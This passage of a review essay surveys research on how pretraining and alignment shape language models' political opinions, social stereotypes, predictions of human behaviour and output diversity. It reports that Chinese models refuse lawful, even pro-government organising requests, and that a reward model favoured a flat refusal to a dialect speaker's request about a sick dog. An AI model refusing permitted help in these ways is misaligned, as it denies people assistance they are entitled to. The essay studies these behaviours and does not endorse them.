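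The direction of a model's opinions may come from pretraining, while their strength, the model's neutrality and its willingness to answer may come from post-training. Post-training raises refusals of culturally sensitive survey questions, which would fit this division. The Alpaca result fits less well, because support for immigration rose by 0.15 while the neutral share barely moved, so opposition must have fallen by about as much.

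Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, offer a more direct test, because their method gets usable answers from base models. They gave a model 60 policy questions with the answers of one member of the Swiss parliament and had it predict that person's answer to a further question. They repeated this for up to 192 members and defined bias as

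bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of members who answered "yes"

In some cases, instruction tuning reversed the direction of the bias. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated by 21 percentage points the share of members who think a child is best off with one parent at home full-time, and the instruction-tuned version underestimated it by 26.5 points. This suggests that pretraining does not always set the direction.

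Adding the bias back to the members' answers shows what the two versions predicted:

| Statement | Members who agreed | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent at home full-time is best for a child | 30% | 51% | 3% |
| Digitalisation brings far more opportunities than risks | 89% | 65% | 90% |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 49% | 46% | 30% |

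On parenting, the base model was almost evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing, which counts as a positive bias only because most members disagreed with the statement. Instruction tuning created a strong opinion where there had been almost none, rather than reversing a conservative one. The same seems true of punishment. On digitalisation, the bias went from −23.5 to about zero, but the base and tuned models both leaned towards "yes".

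This suggests a narrower version of the division. A model can pick up a political leaning from pretraining text that clearly leans one way, and post-training tends to preserve it. Where the base model has almost no leaning, post-training can also determine which side the model takes.

The evidence for this is thin. The test had only seven questions. The 70-billion-parameter base model predicted individual members' answers correctly 54.5% of the time, less than the 61.6% it would have got by always giving the majority answer. An early OLMo base model answered "no" to every question. Haller and colleagues found no consistent liberal or conservative pattern in most models, and they warn that their scores may not measure political bias in general.

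### Values that enter through the reward model

Pretraining can also affect a model's values during post-training, through the reward model used in RLHF. The reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may keep preferences from pretraining that no human rater expressed.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each one to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

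More broadly, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The order reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models. When they trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again, and it persisted across sources and amounts of preference data. This is good evidence that the difference comes from the base model, but it doesn't show what in pretraining caused it.

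A language model trained with such a reward model could learn some of these inherited values along with the raters' preferences. But the study looked at one-word answers, which are very different from opinions on policy, and it does not show that a Llama-based reward model makes a chatbot more libertarian.

### State media in the pretraining text

Governments can influence models they don't regulate by filling the web with their own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this influence in the case of China in *State media control influences large language models*. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for pretraining, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated.

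About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention the country's leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

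The team then ran a causal test, which Ceron and colleagues did not. They continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, each on one of three sets of text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general Chinese web text. They then gave each version the same English-language post-training.

All three training sets made the model's Chinese answers about China more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text said yes, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. Ordinary post-training had not removed the effect,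 which supports the view that pretraining can set the direction of a model's opinion.

Commercial models can be more favourable to a government when prompted in its country's language. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with all answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government in 75% of pairs, compared with about half for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models were more favourable to governments in the local language where the press is less free.

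Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the comparison using current models and 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

These comparisons can't rule out other causes. People who write in Chinese may view China's government more favourably than people who write in English, even without the influence of state media. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone and base their conclusion on all six together.

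Weeber and colleagues found that opinions hardly differ between Western languages, which seems at odds with the gap between languages. But those Western languages share an alphabet and many tokens, and most of the countries concerned have a fairly free press. In the Llama experiment, the effect of scripted Chinese news also spread most to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

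*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in pretraining collections. Censorship also affects training data by keeping some views off the web. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, reports especially strict filtering of Russian-language text on some topics. It argues that web text on these topics is one-sided because laws prohibit other views, not because Russian speakers agree. It also cites a network of more than 190 websites, exposed by a French government agency, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages.

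### Political refusals in Chinese models

States can also influence post-training through the companies they regulate. Chinese law requires online services to filter content and penalises those that don't, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models' answers about Taiwan's sovereignty.

Some of this filtering happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 was tested on 646 politically sensitive topics, the company's interface answered some prompts with only the error message "Content Exists Risk". But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites work by Naseh and colleagues showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models trained on its outputs. A filter on the company's servers could not cause this, so at least part of the behaviour is in the weights.

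The requests that Chinese models refuse suggest that the refusals come from post-training rather than pretraining. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that these models refuse to help organise people much more often than they refuse to express a political position. This holds even when the activity is lawful, nonviolent and supportive of the government. State media in the pretraining text could make a model praise the government, but it probably wouldn't make the model refuse to help with a pro-government rally.

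The models also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone. When models were asked to classify the same kind of request instead of answering it, the three that completed the task correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as non-mobilising, so mistaking criticism for a call to action does not explain the refusals.

It is harder to tell whether favourable answers come from pretraining or post-training than it is for refusals. In Messing's comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. A lean that appears in both languages seems to come from the developer's post-training, because state media in the pretraining data usually affects answers more in the local language. But DeepSeek may also have pretrained on a larger share of Chinese text, and the lean could have spread from that text to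 the model's English answers. Asking a Chinese developer's base model and finished model the same questions in both languages would help show which stage produced the lean.

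## What does alignment do to social stereotypes?

Models learn stereotypes the same way they learn facts, from words that often appear together. In web text, for example, "family" appears near mentions of women more often than near mentions of men. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) cites several studies in which simple models trained only on word co-occurrence showed associations like those psychologists measure in people.

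Post-training clearly changes how models talk about social groups, but it's less clear that it changes what they associate with those groups. Researchers therefore distinguish overt bias, which shows in what a model says about a group named in the prompt, from covert bias. Covert bias shows in how the model responds to cues linked to a group, such as a dialect or associated words. Many papers call the two explicit and implicit bias, terms borrowed from psychology.

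### How researchers test for bias

The simplest way to test a model for stereotypes is to ask it directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 questions that invite a stereotyped answer but don't contain enough information to answer. GPT-4 correctly said there wasn't enough information 98% of the time.

They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their version gives the model a list of words and two group labels, and asks it to write one label after each word. The score is

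bias = (stereotypical share of group a's words) + (stereotypical share of group b's words) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one run, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the choices were "black" and "white", it assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white", for the maximum score of 1. Across eight aligned models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

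Another method uses texts that differ only in dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives that could come next:

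association(x) = average of log[ P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after the dialect version and 0.002 after the standard one, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69. The prompt never mentions race, and both versions mean the same thing, so the difference comes from the dialect.

### Kind words and harsh judgments

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To see what human feedback changes, they compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. These were the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans and with speakers of the dialect:

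| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Contains the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating of the adjectives for the named group rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be chance. The journal version prints −0.22 without its minus sign, but the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it, and only the negative value fits the reported test statistic.

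The gap between overt and covert bias therefore grew because the overt answers improved. This comparison doesn't establish Hofmann and colleagues' warning that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice. The strength of the covert stereotypes rose only from 0.153 to 0.187 (p = 0.3), and the two OpenAI models may differ in more than their use of human feedback.

They attribute the gap to developers looking for open racism and removing it, by filtering the pretraining data and training on human feedback. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, while the web contains parodies of African American English that a model can learn from. Control tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text indicated that a general bias against nonstandard text doesn't account for the stereotypes.

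### Race blindness in Llama 3

A cleaner comparison uses a base model and its own aligned version. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared base and aligned Llama 3 on 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes that link Black people to negative traits, guilt and weapons. Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the same words itself. The team matched the two kinds of prompt in length, phrasing and word order.

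| Prompt | Unbiased result | Base, 70 billion parameters | Aligned, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly removed explicit bias and greatly increased implicit bias. The aligned model's implicit bias depended on the labels. It fell to 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white". It was 93.6% when the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, about the same as in the ordinary version of the prompt.

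Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model treats the ambiguous words as colours, so whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes doesn't come into play. They looked for this inside the 8-billion-parameter models by activation patching. They saved the internal states for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted them at the blank in the question "What does [blank] refer to?", which offered "race" and "color" as answers. Their race-blind score is

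score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

where ΔP is the change in an answer's probability after patching, averaged over layers. A positive score means that the states push the model towards "color".

| Labels in the implicit prompt | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, clearly as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost exactly like colours. Sun and colleagues take the base model's near-zero scores to mean that it represents both meanings. That is doubtful because the base model also scored near zero for names, which have nothing to do with colour. It may just have been bad at answering the question. A second method, in which the models described their own internal states in words, also pointed to race blindness. The aligned model produced 74.4% fewer race-related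 descriptions than the base model.

The team then tried to reverse the effect in the aligned 8-billion-parameter model. They took the states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the implicit prompts. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial terms.

| Intervention | Implicit bias |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| Inserting states that represent race | 71.2% |
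| Fine-tuning layers 1–20 | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning layers 21–32 | 58.7% |

Inserting the states worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. It is better evidence for the proposed cause than fine-tuning is, because it changes only how the model represents two words. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, but its example answers discussed unequal treatment at work, so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination as well as to read "black" as a race. Tuning the early layers also raised the share of test questions that the model left without a clear answer from 0.7% to 3.7%, and tuning the late layers raised it to 17.4%.

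The evidence about the mechanism also calls for caution because it comes from a model that wasn't explicitly unbiased. Before the fine-tuning, the aligned 8-billion-parameter model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts. Base models also follow instructions less reliably than aligned ones, and random answers would pull their implicit score towards 50%. Some of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may therefore come from the aligned model doing the task more consistently.

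It's also debatable whether linking the colour black to bad things is a racial stereotype. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its source. That standard is reasonable for judging a product, but it doesn't show whether alignment strengthened a belief-like association about people or old colour symbolism.

### Stereotypes without a double meaning

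Race blindness can't explain every case, because most names for groups have only one meaning. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". The task may explain the difference, since sorting a list of words isn't much like the questions about social groups that models learn to answer carefully.

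Apsel and Jones's experiment supports this idea. They ran the word-association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The links between race and guilt weakened most, while those for skin tone (words like "dark" and "light") hardly changed. Reasoning also didn't reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of "cause", which often appears near words like "damage". So reasoning seems to help some models recognise a stereotype they have been trained to avoid, but it doesn't suppress learned associations in general. This explanation doesn't account for why Gemini and Llama didn't improve, and the GPT result is less certain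 because it compares two different models.

### Does it help to name the dialect?

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that labelling a text as African American English often increased models' bias against its writer. We would expect the label to reduce this bias if models behave better once race is explicit. The researchers used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and had three aligned models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets either separately or in pairs, and with or without a label naming the dialect.

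They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard English version scores half a point higher on average and the standard deviation is one point, d is 0.5, a medium effect. All three models favoured standard English even when they rated tweets separately, though many of the effects were small. Rating the two versions side by side widened the gap on most traits. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by an average of 52%.

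In side-by-side ratings, naming the dialect widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. In separate ratings, however, it slightly reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Kondapally and colleagues' claim that naming the dialect intensifies bias "across all models and traits" therefore goes beyond their results.

The conflict with Hofmann and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Their overt test named African Americans and included no dialect text. Kondapally and colleagues added a label to text written in the dialect, so the model received both cues, and the label named a way of writing rather than a race. In separate ratings, the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and these ratings could easily reflect distance from standard English instead. Such ratings are still unfair to the writer, but they are a different failure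 from calling the person lazy or dirty.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, while dialect cues led to fewer refusals and less sanitised text. Neither 2026 study tested base models, so neither shows which training stage causes these effects.

### Reward models and the dialect

Preference training could add to dialect bias as well as fail to remove it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer and used a program to translate them into African American English. The reward models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. In standard English, one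 reward model favoured a sympathetic answer that suggested seeing a vet, but in the dialect it favoured a flat refusal.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to standard answers than to their translations into the dialect, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to avoid the dialect. But the result depends on the translations, which may have sounded odd. Speakers of the dialect had rated some of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On tweets and other texts that people had written, nine reward models favoured the dialect, six favoured standard English and two had no significant preference.

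Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models scored answers in standard English higher even when the prompt was in dialect. The gap was about as large as for standard prompts, so it may mostly reflect the same tendency to score translated answers lower. It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

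The loss of accuracy is the more worrying result, because it affects the quality of help people get. One likely cause is that the dialect is rare in preference datasets, as it is in pretraining data. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate by Deas and colleagues that it accounts for 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove so much of it.

### Over-correction

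Alignment can also overcorrect for stereotypes. When Hofmann and colleagues explicitly mentioned African Americans in prompts, GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive, and more positive than those in any of the human stereotype surveys they used. Bai and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to favour gay candidates in decisions. In Sun and colleagues' test with names, the aligned model scored 38.5%, below the unbiased 50%, though refusals could account for some of the difference.

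In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI looked for such reversals in seven recent models. They used about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including caste and accent. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model makes the stereotypical choice, so 0.5 is neutral. When asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156, which means it chose against the stereotype in about 84% of its answers. The seven models averaged 0.537 on this task, which is close to neutral because Haiku's low score offsets others that lean toward the stereotype. If a benchmark treated lower scores as better, Haiku would rank first, even though the group a scenario mentions still strongly affects its answer.

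In Kumar and colleagues' data, a model's bias varies greatly from task to task, so no single benchmark can establish that a model is unbiased. When models were asked to choose a person for a role or resource, the most explicit task, they refused 16.1% of prompts and made the stereotypical choice in 98% of the rest. GPT-5.4-mini was more biased on this task (1.00) than when completing sentences (0.574). These results don't fit Kumar and colleagues' summary in the abstract that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones.

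They also found that refusals protect groups unevenly. Models refused 8.7% of prompts that asked them to match a negative description to a caste, but only 1.0% of those with a positive description. A model that readily picks "Brahmin" for "pure" still ranks the castes, even without describing the others negatively.

### Do word associations predict harmful decisions?

Few people ask a chatbot to sort words between "black" and "white", so a high bias score on such a test may matter little in practice. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested this objection for stereotypes about gender and occupation by comparing three standard bias tests with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users, and English exercises. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the least biased model on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than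 expected by chance.

Bai and colleagues offer evidence on the other side. They had models write short profiles of two people and then decide who should do what, such as which of two job candidates, one Black and one white, should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. The models made biased choices on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and word-association scores predicted these choices better than an older measure based on word embeddings. However, the team designed the decisions around the same stereotypes, and some were close to association tests themselves. In one, the model had to decide which of two children should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Larger models also showed stronger word associations but did not make more biased decisions, which is hard to explain if the associations drive the decisions.

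In their decision tests, which don't rely on word lists, Hofmann and colleagues described imaginary trials to the models in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 22.8% when the defendant used standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The tests show that dialect alone can change a decision, although no court would decide a case on one tweet and these models are now old.

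These findings are compatible because a word-association test can show that a stereotype survived post-training without showing which model will do the most harm in a given job. For a hiring tool, the more informative test is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in dialect or name, both separately and side by side, and compare the tool's decisions.

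## Does alignment make models describe how people ought to behave?

Tests for stereotypes examine a model's own decisions, but social scientists also use models to predict other people's decisions, for example by having them stand in for survey respondents or players in economic experiments. These predictions require a descriptive model, one that reproduces what people actually do, including bluffing and taking revenge. Preference training rewards answers that raters approve of, so it could instead make a model normative, so that its predictions reflect how people ought to act.

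### Predicting people's moves in games

Shapira and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people made in four kinds of game. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value every round. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products for 20 rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to buy. The fourth kind consists of two matrix games, which people played for ten rounds. In these, each player chooses between two moves, and a table gives the payoffs.

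Each prompt contained the rules and the history of the game up to a decision. Shapira and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the permitted choices, without having it generate text, and rescaled them to sum to one, as Zahraei and colleagues did with survey answers. Shapira's team then computed the correlation between each model's predictions and the real choices, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They ran similar tests on matrix games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

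| Setting | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the four repeated games, base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons the team counted, out of 480 possible. The team left out a comparison if either model gave the permitted choices less than 80% of its probability, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. Without these filters, base models won 380 of all 480 comparisons, a smaller share but still a clear majority.

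The tests with matching formats showed that prompt format explains only part of the base models' lead, and wording explains very little of it. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. One wording told the model to maximise its own gain. This should have helped the aligned models if they had merely defaulted to polite behaviour, but they won only 6 of the 106 comparisons that used it.

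Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only by 0.11 in the repeated matrix games.

### Six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

One of the matrix games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. The invented player below starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The last two columns give predicted probabilities of cooperation.

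| Round | Opponent's last move | Player's choice | Descriptive prediction | Normative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cooperates | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Cooperated | Cooperates | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Defected | Defects | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Defected | Defects | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Cooperated | Cooperates | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | Cooperated | Cooperates | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The normative prediction is based on the assumption that decent people cooperate. It never changes, so it can't track the player's choices. It is slightly more accurate than the descriptive prediction in the first two rounds but badly wrong when the player retaliates. The descriptive prediction correlates perfectly with the choices because it is high in exactly the rounds where the player cooperates.

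Game theory has its own norm, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It does no better here because, like "always cooperate", it ignores the history of play. In the last round of a game of known length, a rational player has no future cooperation to protect and defects. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first, so the player defects in every round.

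The real results changed between rounds in the same way. In round 1, aligned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From round 2 onwards, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8.

### What the reversal supports

Aligned models beat base models at predicting people by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games, with a majority in all 12 types of game, and by 2.2 to 1 on lotteries, so post-training does not simply damage a model's ability to predict people. People stay fairly close to theory in one-shot games. Their choices correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.62 across 2,416 games. The aligned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average and the base models' at 0.28. Alignment therefore seems to move predictions towards a norm, which helps where people follow that norm.

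It is less clear which norm this is. Shapira and colleagues argue that raters reward cooperative and fair answers. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, fairness favours cooperating, while the equilibrium is to defect. Being closer to equilibrium therefore suggests textbook knowledge more than a norm of cooperation and fairness, and the paper acknowledges that one-shot games are common in training text.

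The history of a game could also explain the base models' advantage without any appeal to norms. A base model learns to continue any document, so it may be better at picking up an individual player's habits from earlier rounds. Its advantage disappears in round 1, when there are no earlier rounds to draw on. Repeated games in which people follow the norm throughout would help separate the two explanations. Aligned models should predict those games better if the difference comes from a normative bias, but base models should still do better if it comes from their ability to continue patterns.

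### A test on 26 million responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) covered far more kinds of behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They measured how human-like a model is by its loss on the participants' responses, where a lower loss means a more human-like model.

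In one transcript, a participant judging whether strings of letters are English words presses the "not a word" key for "seaplane". A model that predicts people's responses well must give such mistakes some probability, but training that rewards correct answers lowers that probability.

Post-training worsened the fit in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average effect was d = 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, both below the 0.2 that conventionally counts as small. But the gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models' fit kept improving.

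The gap was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which studies how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers, and that base models have an advantage on language tasks because they are models of human language.

Overconfidence is a simpler explanation, but it isn't the only cause. Post-training often increases overconfidence, which raises a model's loss even when the model favours the same option as most people. Overconfidence alone would leave post-trained models picking people's most common choice as often as base models do, but Binz and colleagues found that they picked it less often in the experiments with a fixed set of options.

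Some of the loss may also have little to do with human behaviour. Post-trained models are worse at predicting ordinary text. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss per word. Post-training raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 9.9 to 13.9. By comparison, the 13-billion-parameter base model's perplexity was only 1.1 lower than that of the 7-billion-parameter base model. The post-trained models did better on some features of dialogue.

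Binz and colleagues found that aligned models fit worse in every domain, including risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found that they did better on lotteries. The different measures may explain part of this disagreement, because the loss penalises overconfidence, unlike a correlation. The prompts also differ. A Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, so most predictions are more like predicting a later round of a game than the first.

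Adding a participant's age, nationality, education or questionnaire answers to the prompt hardly changed how well models fitted people's behaviour (by between −0.02 and 0.02). But Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human data from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, fitted people better on tasks outside its training data (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like if it trains the model to match human behaviour.

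### Fewer different answers

A good model of people should also vary as much as people do. Lake and colleagues showed that an aligned model's answers differ less from one another, but that some of the lost variety reappears within each answer. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety between answers in three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the vectors. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

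| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the answers of only two teacher models during SFT, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data affects when variety disappears. But Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's own SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. RL-Zero kept its variety but was much less reliable, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K against 93% for Think.

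In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from the finished models were about as varied as 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories became more similar in meaning, so someone who read only one story would probably not notice the loss of variety.

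Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the team compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a coding test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) show the narrowing in fiction in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models with prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and an Elias in 26%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels.

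Alignment changes style as well. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) had 16 models continue the first 500 words of human texts, then compared the continuations with the rest of the originals on sets of grammatical features that linguists use to distinguish genres. In English, most models wrote in a more informational and less personal style than the human authors. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the originals. Between GPT-3.5's text-completion mode and its chat version, style differed most in fiction and barely at all in news and academic writing. The completion mode had also gone through RLHF, so this comparison probably understates the effect of alignment.

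Few studies of variety in models' answers measure how much people vary on the same prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into just two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer images. It also found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for near-identical answers, simply because they answered the same prompt. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell how much more models rely on the river metaphor than people do.

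### Why variety shrinks

The training objective can narrow the output by itself. At its optimum, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so an unusual correct solution remains less likely than the usual one. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, even a slight difference in reward produces a large difference in probability. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, therefore argue that the objective causes the collapse regardless of the algorithm used to optimise it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

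These arguments apply to the optimum, and training may stop well before reaching it. Olmo's RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety even though it was trained for reward with no KL penalty.

Another proposed cause lies in the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α·log π_ref(y|x) + noise

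where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

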